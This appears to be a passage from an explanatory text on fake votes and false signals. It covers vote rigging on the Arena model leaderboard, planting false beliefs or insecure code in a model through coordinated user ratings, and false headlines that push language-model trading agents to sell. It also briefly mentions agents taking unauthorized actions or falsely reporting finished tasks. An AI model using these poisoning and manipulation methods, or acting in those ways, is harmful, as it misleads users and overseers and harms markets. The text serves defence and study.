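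If no such test is possible, a receiver can assume some hidden correlation between the reports and calculate how many independent reports they count as. The correlation matters little for a few reports but more as the number grows. At a correlation of 0.1, two reports count as 1.8 independent ones, ten count as 5.3, and a hundred count as 9.2, and no number of reports can count as more than ten.

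## Sybil votes that rank and train language models

Sybil votes are harder to spot than copied reports, because a vote contains no names, dates or wording that could show it is fake. Public leaderboards rank language models by anonymous votes from visitors, who choose which of two answers they prefer. Developers also train models on anonymous thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users.

### From votes to ranks

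The best-known leaderboard, Arena, began as a research project called Chatbot Arena at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). People also bet on which company has the best model. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model*, which refers to Arena's text leaderboard, reports about $1.95 million in trading on November's markets.

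Arena gives each model a score, using a statistical model called Bradley-Terry:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A model 100 points ahead should win 64% of the votes, and one 10 points ahead should win 51.4%. Arena picks the scores that best fit all the votes.

False votes affect a model's score most when it has few real votes. Suppose a model has won half of 1,000 battles against rivals with equal scores. Fifty false wins would bring it to 550 out of 1,050 and raise its score by about 17 points. If it had already fought 50,000 battles, the same fifty wins would raise its score by a third of a point. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard, and models typically get more. The site may also show new models more often, which helps it rank them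 quickly but gives a manipulator more chances to vote for them.

### How many false votes it takes

A manipulator first has to work out which model wrote which answer. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) did this in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* by training simple classifiers on the words in each model's answers. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers recognized most target models more than 95% of the time.

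The researchers then added false votes to a simulated leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real votes. Their manipulator voted only when the classifier detected the target model. The table also lists how many battles the manipulator had to start, which is far more than the number of votes it cast because any one model appeared in only about 1.5% of battles.

| Move | False votes | Battles started |
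|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th place | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st place | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th place | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th place | 381 | 24,000 |

A manipulator can also use the other 98.5% of battles, in which the target does not appear, because the scores depend on one another. If the target is just behind model C, a vote for model D over C lowers C's score and may let the target overtake it. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this on a similar set of votes in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. With 20,000 battles, voting only on the target raised it by about four places on average, while voting on every battle raised it by about ten. In one test, the target rose five or six places without appearing in any battle.

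Those results assume that the manipulator always knows which models are answering. In a smaller simulation with 25 models and a classifier that made mistakes, a manipulator who had the past voting records raised a model by about five places on average, and one who saw only the published scores raised it by about three.

The newest study, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), used a public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Fewer than 2,000 false votes, or 2% of the total, were often enough to raise a model two or three places. With up to 10,000, some models rose by as many as 20 places. The number of false votes needed grew roughly in line with the total number of votes on the leaderboard. Arena's text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, 2% of which would be about 100,000. Its smaller leaderboards, such as those for coding and search, are closer in size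 to the one in the study.

Models climbed the ranking most easily when many others had slightly higher scores. Because these climbs require only small changes in score, they do less harm to anyone who reads the scores instead of the ranks. A model might climb five places by gaining 10 points, but it would still be expected to win only about 51% of its battles against a model it had previously tied with. A developer should therefore treat models with similar scores as equals and choose between them by price or by testing them on the developer's own tasks.

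### Honest votes on chosen questions

Users can manipulate rankings without casting false votes. Fleisig and colleagues simulated users who wrote all their prompts in a language the target model handled unusually well, then voted for the better answer. With prompts in Hungarian, one model rose from 33rd to 18th place. These users don't need to identify the models, and checking whether their votes are sincere would not expose them.

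Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts, for example by language, and giving each group equal weight. This would stop a large number of Hungarian prompts from dominating the ranking, but it could give false votes in rare languages more influence. Suppose 100,000 votes cover 40 languages, and one language has only 20 votes. Each language would count for 2.5% of the ranking, so each of those 20 votes would have 125 times the weight of an average vote. A site would have to require a minimum number of votes per group or give small groups less weight.

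Manipulators can also raise a target model's rank by adding copies of a weaker model that the target often beats but its close rivals struggle against. Ten copies raised one model from 19th to 4th place. Fleisig and colleagues reduced the largest such gain from 15 places to 8 by giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.7 places to 2.8. A similar tactic, nominating extra candidates, has been studied in Kiribati and Nauru, island nations that have both used elections in which voters rank the candidates. Studies that the researchers cite found it far less effective in Nauru, where lower rankings count for much less.

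### What the operators changed

Both 2025 teams warned the platform in August and September 2024, before publishing. Arena already used Cloudflare to block bots, limited each user's activity, looked for abnormal voting patterns, and threw out votes when an answer revealed the model's name. Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with the developers on further defences, and by January 2025 the site was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. The developers said at the time that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the rankings.

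None of the three studies tampered with the live leaderboard. They show how sensitive the ranking method is to votes that get counted, but not how many false votes would get past the filters.

Arena has since published its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check the calculations. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into battles between two randomly chosen models in March 2026, and began counting those votes in May. The extra honest votes dilute false ones. They also favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one the user had been chatting with, and Arena now corrects for both biases.

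In June, Arena added a leaderboard that ranks agents using votes and user behaviour, such as whether users download the files an agent makes or ask it to try again. In October, it added an Alignment Index, which measures how often agents take unauthorized actions or falsely report that they have finished a task. Faking a whole working session should take more effort than clicking a button to vote, but one party could still run many sessions from many accounts.

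### Ratings that change what a model tells others

Developers can also train models on votes. Arena's *How It Works* says that the site shares some user feedback with model developers. Many chatbots also have their own thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could plant a false belief in a language model by rating its answers. Because users can influence the model's answers but can't write them, the user asked the model to flip a coin and give one of two prepared answers. One described the "wag", an invented creature, as an African animal, and the other said no such species was known. The user then rated the false answer up and the true one down.

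The researchers mixed 200 of these ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on all of them. They used KTO, which makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted answers less likely. They then asked the model about wags, without mentioning a coin, and gave it two statements to choose from.

| What the ratings promoted | Chose the false or unsafe option |
|---|---|
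| Invented animal, before training | 5% |
| Invented animal, coin flip only | 51% |
| Invented animal, coin flip plus the question itself | 65% |
| False financial news, before training | 34% |
| False financial news, after training | 81% |
| Insecure computer code, after training | 53% |

A model picking at random would score 50% on such a test. The 51% for the invented animal shows that training removed the model's preference for the correct answer, but it is weak evidence that the model came to treat wags as real. The result for financial news is stronger evidence. Scores on a short general-knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who ran only standard benchmarks might not notice the damage.

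Adding honest ratings did not help much. When 100 malicious ratings on financial news were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false story 73% of the time. On a leaderboard, honest voters also judge the target model, and their votes help offset the malicious ones. In training, hardly anyone else asks about the planted claim, so almost no ratings oppose the false ones. So a developer who estimates that only 1% of all ratings are malicious could miss a topic where nearly all the ratings are malicious.

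The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 ratings, 40% of them malicious, the model did not repeat the claims about invented animals or financial news. With 10,000 ratings, half of them malicious, it repeated them in 16% of its answers. Insecure code, however, appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions after the standard 200 malicious ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to introduce a new fact.

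The training method also mattered. With DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the figures for the invented animal were 11% on the two-choice test and 5% in open-ended answers. These are far below 51% or 65%, although Hillel and colleagues describe the result as comparable to KTO's. The DPO result still suggests that the weakness isn't confined to KTO. Commercial developers may also filter their feedback in ways these experiments did not include.

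The study proposes no tested defence. One possible defence would be to limit how many ratings each account can give on any one topic. With a limit of ten, the 100 malicious ratings on financial news would have required ten accounts. Another would be to discard ratings when the user's prompt dictated the answer. Honest users would lose little, because such ratings contain hardly any information about what they find helpful.

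### When splitting an account pays

Limits per account give a manipulator a reason to open more accounts. Weighting each account by a stake, such as the money it has deposited, can solve this, depending on the formula.

Let w(s) be the voting weight of an account with stake s. Someone who holds a + b in total can keep it in one account or split it between two. Splitting never pays only if, for every a and b,

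w(a + b) ≥ w(a) + w(b)

The table applies four rules to a total stake of 100.

| Weight of an account | One account of 100 | A hundred accounts of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, whatever the stake | 1 | 100 |
| Square root of the stake | 10 | 100 |
| Equal to the stake | 100 | 100 |
| Square of the stake | 10,000 | 100 |

Using the square root of the stake limits the influence of the rich, which designers may like, but only if the rich can't open more accounts. Someone with 100 times the stake then gets only ten times the weight. Squaring the stake discourages splitting but rewards pooling, so large holders gain even more influence. For neither splitting nor pooling to increase influence, the weight of a combined stake must equal the total weight of its parts. Then w(2) = 2w(1), w(3) = 3w(1) and so on, so weight must be proportional to stake. Under that rule, a company that deposits $10,000 has the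 same influence as 1,000 people who deposit $10 each.

Charging a fee for each account can partly protect square-root weighting from manipulators who split their stakes. Suppose a unit of weight is worth $1 to the manipulator. Splitting a stake of 100 between two accounts raises its weight from 10 to 14.1, so a fee of $5 per account makes the split unprofitable. But splitting a stake of 10,000 raises its weight from 100 to 141, a gain worth $41. A fee high enough to stop the largest holders from splitting would keep many ordinary voters out.

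### What the defences cost honest voters

Huang, Nasr and colleagues add up a manipulator's costs as

cost = accounts needed × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of the classifier

The classifier cost the researchers about $440. The next table applies the formula to the 206,000 battles needed to move the fifth-place model to first. For illustration, it assumes that solving a puzzle costs $0.002, an account with an email address costs $0.10, and one with a verified phone number costs $5. The $2.20 for each new prompt is the researchers' own estimate of the cost of training a new classifier.

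| Defence | Manipulator's cost | Cost to honest voters |
|---|---|---|
| None | $440 | – |
| Puzzle for every action | $850 | A few seconds each time |
| 100 actions per email account | $650 | Heavy users lose votes |
| 100 actions per phone-verified account | $10,700 | Less privacy, and heavy users lose votes |
| Reject repeated prompts | $453,000 | Common questions don't count |

Min and colleagues' results cast doubt on the apparent bargain in the last row. They trained one classifier in a few hours and tested it on the real site's answers to prompts it had never seen. It correctly identified between 22 and 30 of every 30 answers. A manipulator with such a classifier wouldn't need to train a new one for each prompt.

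A rate limit does little if accounts are easy to get, and a strict one restricts the most active honest users. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest basing the limit on honest users' behaviour, for instance on the median. About half of those users would reach a limit set at the median. A looser limit would spare them but let each false account cast more votes.

Checking that each account belongs to a different person makes extra accounts more expensive, and most people already have the email address or phone number the check requires. But Huang, Nasr and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous. For example, someone might avoid asking about an illness, so the ranking would reflect fewer of the questions people have.

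Deposits work less well for votes than for sales claims. A preference can't be proved false, so the site could confiscate a deposit only for some other offence, such as running several accounts. If the site never caught anyone, a manipulator who deposited $10,000 for a month would lose only the interest, about $42 at 5% a year.

Another option is to give more weight to voters with a good record, but a good record is hard to define. If it means agreeing with the current ranking, a manipulator can score better than an honest voter. Honest people disagree with the ranking in 36% of battles between models 100 points apart, while a manipulator who targets one model can follow the published ranking in the other 98.5% of battles. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that publishing slightly altered scores helps expose people who copy them, but everyone else sees a less accurate leaderboard. Min and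 colleagues found that a manipulator who voted normally about 20% of the time cut the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of the gain in rank.

They also tried discarding votes against any model with at least a 70% expected chance of winning, but the best strategies still raised the target by six or seven places. If a favourite has a 75% chance of winning, this rule discards the quarter of honest votes that go against it and makes it seem unbeatable. The rule would also delay recognition of a model that had improved.

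A record based on questions with known answers would be fairer to voters with unusual tastes. The site could mix in mathematics problems, for example, and give less weight to people who often choose wrong solutions. This would reduce the influence of careless voters, but a manipulator could answer the test questions correctly and lie on the rest.

### Tying an agent to an owner

Identity checks become harder when AI agents vote, shop or post on people's behalf, because copying an agent takes seconds. A website could give each owner one vote, even if they have 200 agents, but it would need proof of who owns each agent.

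*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a secret digital key proves only that somebody holds it. The holder may have stolen the key or swapped the agent's program for another. The paper's system adds three checks. The agent runs only after matching its operator's biometric data, such as a fingerprint, to the owner's. A public blockchain registry links the agent to a person whose identity an approved institution has verified, without publishing that person's details. When the agent deals with a stranger, it also supplies a cryptographic proof that it is running the registered program. In the researchers' prototype, checking a proof took milliseconds.

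The approved institution serves as the central authority that Douceur thought necessary, so the scheme is only as reliable as that institution's checks. If two institutions each verified the same person without comparing records, that person could count as two owners.

Honest owners would lose some privacy. They would have to give an institution their identity documents, and anyone could see which agents in the registry belonged to the same unnamed owner. If someone connected that owner to a real name, they could trace all the agents' public activity to that person. Owners would also have to register an agent again every time they updated its program, because Lin and colleagues identify each agent by a fingerprint of its program.

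A verified owner can still instruct an agent to vote dishonestly, and the proof would correctly show that the agent was running its registered program. Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede that a manipulator with enough money could hire real people to vote. A company with 1,000 employees could also ask each of them to vote for its model, and every identity would be genuine.

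## False headlines read by trading agents

On the evening of 24 August 2000, a 23-year-old named Mark Jakob emailed a press release to his former employer, Internet Wire, which distributes company announcements. The release appeared to come from Emulex, a Californian maker of computer-network components. It falsely stated that Emulex's chief executive had resigned, that the company would revise a reported profit to a loss, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, was investigating its accounts. Internet Wire published the release at 9:30 the next morning.

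A news service ran a headline about the Emulex press release at 10:13. In the next 16 minutes, 2.3 million shares changed hands and the price fell from $103.94 to $43, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001). Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex told it the release was fake. The price reached $130 when trading resumed that afternoon and closed at $105.75.

The correction restored the share price but did not reverse the earlier trades. Nasdaq said SEC rules prevented it from canceling sales made before the halt, according to CNNfn's *Emulex hoax investigated* (2000). Someone who sold 100 shares at $43 and bought them back at the close lost $6,275. The SEC's *United States of America v. Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001) put investors' total losses at $110 million, more than 450 times what Jakob made.

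Jakob also profited from the correction. The SEC (2000) alleged that he had sold borrowed Emulex shares, betting that the price would fall, and closed that bet during the crash for a profit of about $54,000. He then made another $186,000 by buying 3,500 shares at the low price and selling them after the rebound. Jakob could leave it to Emulex to withdraw the false signal, whereas a spoofer has to cancel the false orders. He was arrested within a week and later sentenced to 44 months in prison.

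Prices don't always recover from a false headline the same day. In September 2008, a six-year-old article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company resurfaced online, and traders took it for new. The shares fell by as much as 76% within minutes and ended the day down 11.2%, even though traders knew about the mistake by then. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2011), in *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise*, used the overall market, other airlines' shares and the oil price to estimate what the shares would have been worth without the article. The share price took about a week to return to that estimate, and they found no explanation for the delay.

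### Models that sell the whole position

People made the Emulex trades or wrote the programs that did, but language-model agents now read news and trade on it themselves. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, reviewed 15 published designs for such agents. None of the papers describes an agent that both records where a news item came from and looks for a second source before acting. None describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model to respond. Seven designs have public code, none of which enforces a loss limit outside the model. The designs are mostly research prototypes, so a firm that uses one with real money may add such controls.

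To see how models respond to false news, the researchers told each of three models that it held 300 shares of a large company and asked for a single buy, sell or hold order. Some prompts included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. Others contained one of four hoaxes that had moved real markets. The table shows how often each model sold.

| False item | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
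|---|---|---|---|
| Unsourced report of an SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from a hacked Associated Press account, 2013 | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold on the SEC report, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. Luna was not consistently cautious. It usually held after the Associated Press tweet and the Pentagon report, explaining that the news needed confirmation, but it sold on the SEC report, which had no source.

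The researchers had changed "Barack Obama" to "the President" in the Associated Press tweet. With the original name, Gemini sold only 28% of the time, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. Recognizing a famous hoax is different from judging a claim, and it would not help Gemini with a new hoax.

### Four hundred agents and one headline

A single agent selling 300 shares hardly affects a market. To find out what many would do, Wang and Saxena simulated an hour of trading in one stock with a true value of $100. Each agent held 300 shares and sold as often as the real models had. It made one decision every four minutes, which is roughly how long a popular open-source trading agent takes. The agents did not all decide at once, and the false SEC report reached 14 out of 15 of them.

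The other important participants were value traders, who knew the true value and bought 80 shares per second for every dollar the price was below it. This allows a rough estimate of how far steady selling should push the price down:

fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80

If someone sells 120,000 shares evenly over ten minutes, or 200 per second, the price should settle about $2.50 below its true value. In the simulation it fell by 2.6%. Four hundred agents together hold the same number of shares but sell within four minutes. If 14 out of 15 agents sell, that is 467 shares per second, and the price should settle about $5.80 below its true value. In the simulation it fell by about 9.6%, probably because each agent sold 300 shares in one order and because the simulation made the price more sensitive to orders when it was moving quickly.

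The researchers counted any fall of at least 5% as a crash. The false headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, in 92% with 200, and in every run with 300 or more. With 400 agents, it caused a crash in every run for all three models.

Several of the assumptions favour a crash. The simulated stock is thinly traded, and a stock five times as easy to trade needed about 1,500 agents for a near-certain crash. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, although 600 still did so in 97%. The assumption that no value traders believe the headline works against a crash. In the Emulex case, many traders believed the release, so agents would have added their sales to an existing fall.

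The simulation is therefore better evidence of how a crash could happen than of how many agents it would take. Giving 200 DeepSeek agents different personalities, such as a cautious retiree and a day trader, cut the crash rate to 4%, but with 400 agents the market still crashed every time.

The researchers also tested three controls. The table shows the average deepest fall after the false headline with 400 DeepSeek agents.

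| Control | Deepest fall |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| Stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% | 3.6% |
| Freeze new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall | 1.1% |
| Act on a headline only if a second source confirms it | 0.1% |

Confirmation worked best because the simulated headline never had a second source. When the check failed for half of the agents, for instance because another outlet had copied the story, the market crashed in 88% of runs. The trading freeze doesn't depend on judging the news, but it also interrupts honest trading. With 400 Gemini agents, it halted trading an average of 2.4 times per calm hour because the agents' own trades moved the price.

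Two familiar safeguards did badly. In 300 runs, the trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never started after the headline, because the price fell gradually enough to stay within the permitted band. A stop-loss, which sells a position automatically after a set loss, made the fall much worse. The first automatic sales pushed other agents past their limits, and in 400 of 450 runs the price lost more than half its value. An agent that reaches its loss limit should therefore stop trading instead of selling everything.

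### How one false item becomes real orders

A false headline costs its sender almost nothing, but it can lead trading agents to commit real money. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), Wang and Saxena measured how false headlines affected a simple trading agent that followed 15 US stocks. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and now old model. Before each test, they recorded what the agent would do with the genuine news alone.

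Without any added text, the agent's decision stayed the same across 150 repeats. Adding false information changed it in 62% of 3,750 runs. Adding text that tried to give the agent new instructions, which many security tests look for, changed it in 14% of 3,000 runs. The difference makes sense because an agent can refuse a stranger's instructions but has to act on news to do its job.

More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of tests with five of the strongest false items, about the same as the older GPT-4o. Much stronger models have since appeared, and these tests can't show how they would respond.

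The researchers also replayed two months of real prices with an agent that had $10,000 and could borrow $10,000 more. Each false story with good news led it to buy about $16,000 of stock. A thousand such agents reading the same story could therefore place up to $16 million of buy orders. The replay used historical prices, so it could not show how far those orders would have moved the market.

Human traders often disagree about a rumour. Some sell, some wait, and others buy because they think the price has fallen too far. Agents that share a news feed and run on a few similar models have less reason to disagree, so there may be fewer buyers when they all want to sell. An exchange that looks for orders meant to be cancelled, as a spoofer's are, would not flag these sales, because the agents intend to trade.

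A filter that reads each item separately can't distinguish a false report from a true one if both are worded the same way. If it blocks items with the signs of credibility that the agent responds to, it will also block real news. Using several agents helped more. Three analysts each assessed the same stock, another agent combined their views, and a trader acted on the result. False items changed this group's decision in 9% of runs, compared with 75% for a single agent on the same test. When three analysts debated instead, false items changed the decision in 74% of runs, perhaps because the analysts mistook one another's repetition of the story for agreement.

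### After the correction

When a sender or someone else withdraws a false report, an agent can return to its earlier belief, keep the new one, or learn something from the withdrawal itself. The right response depends on what the withdrawal shows. The false Emulex release claimed to come from the company itself, so the company's denial was strong evidence that it was fake. A company's denial of an anonymous accusation is weaker evidence, because a guilty company would probably deny it too. In either case, an agent that learns a release was fake should also give less weight to the next one from the same distributor.

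When a signal is retracted, people tend to return only part of the way to their earlier belief. In *Retractions*, Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2025) asked participants to guess the colour of a "truth ball" hidden in a box among "noise balls", half of them blue and half yellow. Participants saw the colour of each ball drawn, but not whether it was the truth ball. Later they either saw another draw or learned that an earlier draw had been a noise ball.

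Suppose the box holds four noise balls. A blue draw should then raise the belief that the truth ball is blue from 50% to 60%. Either learning that the draw was noise or seeing a yellow draw next should bring the belief back to 50%. But people's beliefs moved about half as far after a retraction as after an equivalent new draw. If a yellow draw took someone from 60% back to 50%, a retraction would take them only to about 55%. Retractions also took people longer to process, and worked better when they concerned the latest draw.

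A correction that explains what was false may work better than a notice that a story has been withdrawn. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers told participants that a model had misled them, and another copy of the model then rebutted each false claim. Belief in the conspiracy fell by 19 points, to below its level before the model misled them.

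Language models also fail to fully revise their beliefs. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes agents in simulated physical environments that kept their earlier beliefs despite seeing evidence against them. In one example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent had noted that it was in the bathroom with a pot containing an unknown substance. It then saw that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. It corrected the location in its notes but not the pot's contents, and the wrong location later reappeared.

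Deleting the false report may not be enough either. In *When Generated Information Returns* (2026), researchers removed false details from earlier articles and asked two models to write new ones. The false claims came back, because a model can reproduce a detail removed from one document by drawing on its other material.

An agent that corrects a false belief still has to deal with what it did while it held that belief. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents partway through planning tasks, after they had saved a wrong value. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over from that point. The model got 66% of the next few values right when given a truthful note about the mistake and the correct value, compared with 51% when given an empty note of the same length. Rewriting the history as if the agent had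 saved the correct value all along lowered accuracy on those next values from 50% to 44%.

A trading agent could face the same problem, although these tasks did not involve trading. Suppose it sells 300 shares because of a false headline, and its operator then deletes both the headline and the sale from its memory. The agent's belief about the company may be right again, but the agent will believe it still owns the shares. A better record would include the sale, the price, and the fact that the reason for selling turned out to be false. The agent could then decide whether to buy the shares back.

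### The value of waiting

Since a correction can't reverse a trade, an agent may do better to wait for confirmation. Suppose it owns a stock and reads bad news about it. Selling at once gains $5 per share if the news is true and loses $10 if it is false. Waiting gains only $3 if the news is true, because the price will already have fallen, and nothing if it is false. If p is the probability that the news is true, selling at once is better on average when

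5p − 10(1 − p) > 3p

This simplifies to p > 10/12, or about 83%. At 70% confidence, selling at once gains $0.50 on average, while waiting gains $2.10. An agent that sold whenever it expected a profit would sell at any confidence above 67%, so it would often sell too soon.

The strongest objection to waiting is that it costs the most when the news is real. If an agent is 95% confident that the news is true, selling at once gains $4.25 per share on average and waiting gains $2.85, so an agent that always waited would give up $1.40 per share. In a fast market, the price may have finished falling before any confirmation arrives. In the table, the loss from false news stays at $10, and the gain from waiting when the news is true varies.

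| Gain from waiting if true | Cost of delay | Confidence needed to sell at once |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | $1 | 91% |
| $3 | $2 | 83% |
| $1 | $4 | 71% |
| $0 | $5 | 67% |

A poor check also makes waiting less useful. If one false story in five is wrongly confirmed, and acting on it still loses $10, the threshold falls from 83% to 80%. In the Emulex case, Bloomberg, Dow Jones and CBS MarketWatch all carried the story, so an agent that counted outlets would have thought it well supported. A phone call to Emulex would have exposed the hoax. Internet Wire said its policy was to call and verify its sources, but Emulex said nobody had called. An agent may also be able to pay for a check instead of waiting for one.

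The objection is weaker when many agents sell together. Wang and Saxena also simulated true news that lowered the stock's value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below its new value, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the freeze and loss limits, the price ended within 0.1% of its new value. A fast agent that sold before the others could still have gained, but an agent that needs four minutes to decide may lose that early gain to faster traders.

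Wang and Saxena suggest limiting how much of its portfolio an agent can change in response to an unconfirmed report, though they have not tested how well this works. If each of 400 agents could sell only a quarter of its shares before confirmation, together they would sell as many as 100 agents selling everything. In the simulated market, 100 DeepSeek agents caused a crash in only 2% of runs. If the news were true, each agent would lose part of the benefit of selling early but would still have sold some shares before the price fell.

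## Agents that can pay to check a claim

An agent that doubts a claim can sometimes spend money or time to check it, for example by buying a report on a used car's history or calling the company named in a headline. Checking every claim would be slow and expensive, so the agent has to decide which ones to check. It also has to act on what it finds, which language models often fail to do.

### When a check is worth its price

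A check helps only if it can change what the agent does:

value of a check = chance that it changes the decision × loss avoided when it does

Suppose an agent is considering a used car whose seller says it has never been in an accident. If that is true, the car is worth $600 more than its price, and if it is false, $2,400 less. A history report would settle the question. The report is worth buying if the expected gain from knowing the answer before deciding is more than the fee.

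| Belief that the claim is true | Without the report | Chance the report changes the decision | Loss avoided | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Buy | 1% | $2,400 | $24 |
| 90% | Buy | 10% | $2,400 | $240 |
| 80% | Either | 20% | $2,400 | $480 |
| 60% | Don't buy | 60% | $600 | $360 |
| 10% | Don't buy | 10% | $600 | $60 |

In the last two rows, the loss avoided is the good deal the agent would otherwise have missed. The report is worth most at 80%, where the agent is indifferent between buying and walking away.

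Real checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose a mechanic spots 70% of cars that have been in an accident but raises a false alarm about 10% of those that haven't. If the agent is 90% sure the seller's claim is true, the inspection avoids an average loss of $168 but costs the agent an average of $54 in good deals turned down, so it is worth $114. If the agent is 99% sure, the inspection is worth nothing, because the claim would still be 93% likely to be true after a warning and the agent should buy the car anyway.

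Whether an agent should pay for a check depends on the stakes as well as its belief. If the belief stays at 90% and the mechanic charges $50, the agent should buy the car without an inspection when a false claim would cost it less than about $1,490. If a false claim could cost more than about $14,530, perhaps because hidden damage might cause a crash, the agent should walk away without paying the mechanic. Even a clean inspection would leave a 3.6% chance of damage, so the expected gain from buying the car would not cover the fee.

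In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that this pattern holds in general for an imperfect check that is cheap enough. They study agents that rely on old notes. For example, a two-month-old shipping address may be good enough for posting printed documents, but not for posting something valuable. Their program, AMV-Guard, estimates how likely each remembered fact behind an action is to be wrong, and buys a check only if it is worth the cost. In 640 test tasks, it spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and both approved every safe action and no harmful ones. In a second test environment, a simpler version saved 21%, but approved slightly fewer safe actions and completed slightly fewer tasks.

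Checks are also less useful when false claims are rare. Suppose a program catches 90% of invented citations and wrongly flags 10% of real ones. If 30% of citations are invented, about four in five of its warnings are right, but if 1% are invented, only one in twelve is. *HALLMARK* (2026) therefore concludes that using language models to check citations makes sense mainly where invented citations are common, or where a person reviews the warnings.

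### Models that buy the wrong checks

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 invented tasks involving unreliable partners. Each task had three decisions, and the rules stated every cost and probability, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly. In 74 of the tasks, the model could begin by paying to test one of its partners. Testing was the best choice in 42 of them and a waste of money in the other 32.

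Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of those 32 tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 26. Across all the models, more than half of the 108 needless tests would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved what the model did next. In one task, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced later losses by 0.046 on average. The models skipped useful tests less often, though Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped one in 8 of the 42 tasks where testing was best.

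Needless checking isn't inevitable. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 314 of the 324 tasks.

An agent can also learn about its partners from ordinary work, without paying for a test. In one task, two advisers each suggest a route. Because one route may fail, booking both costs slightly less at first than relying on one adviser (1.837 compared with 1.860). But booking both reveals only whether at least one route worked, while relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right. Over all three rounds, relying on one adviser costs less (8.681 compared with 9.282). Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 booked both routes. Sonnet readily paid for explicit tests, but it chose the more informative way of working in only 1 of 15 tasks like this one.

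*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether models make better choices when given the relevant probabilities, using questions that a model could either answer at once or look up for a smaller reward. If a lookup reduces the reward by a tenth and raises the chance of a right answer from 75% to 80%, the model should answer at once, because its expected reward is 75% of the full amount without the lookup and 72% (0.9 × 80%) with it. Applying this rule requires a good estimate of the model's accuracy, so the researchers corrected the model's stated confidence using its record on earlier questions. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3. With these estimates in the prompt, agents made better trade-offs between accuracy and the reward lost by checking.

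Chu and Huang got less encouraging results when they gave models the exact probabilities in 24 of their tasks. Haiku corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four of six and made three new ones. Most of the original choices were already right, which left more room for new mistakes than for corrections. Probabilities seem to help most when the model's own estimates are poor and the decision rule is simple.

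Agents can also spend a limited budget on checking the wrong claims. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), agents inherited notes from earlier work. When a note stated a constraint as settled, agents looked into its origin in only about one episode in five. When researchers removed that statement, agents looked into the origin in about seven in ten. Roughly three in four decisions still followed the constraint once it was out of date. A sender may therefore be able to avoid a check by presenting a claim as settled.

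### MixTalk

The partners in Chu and Huang's tasks were unreliable but mostly weren't trying to deceive. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) presents a game called MixTalk, in which a sender has reasons to mislead and a receiver chooses which claims to check.

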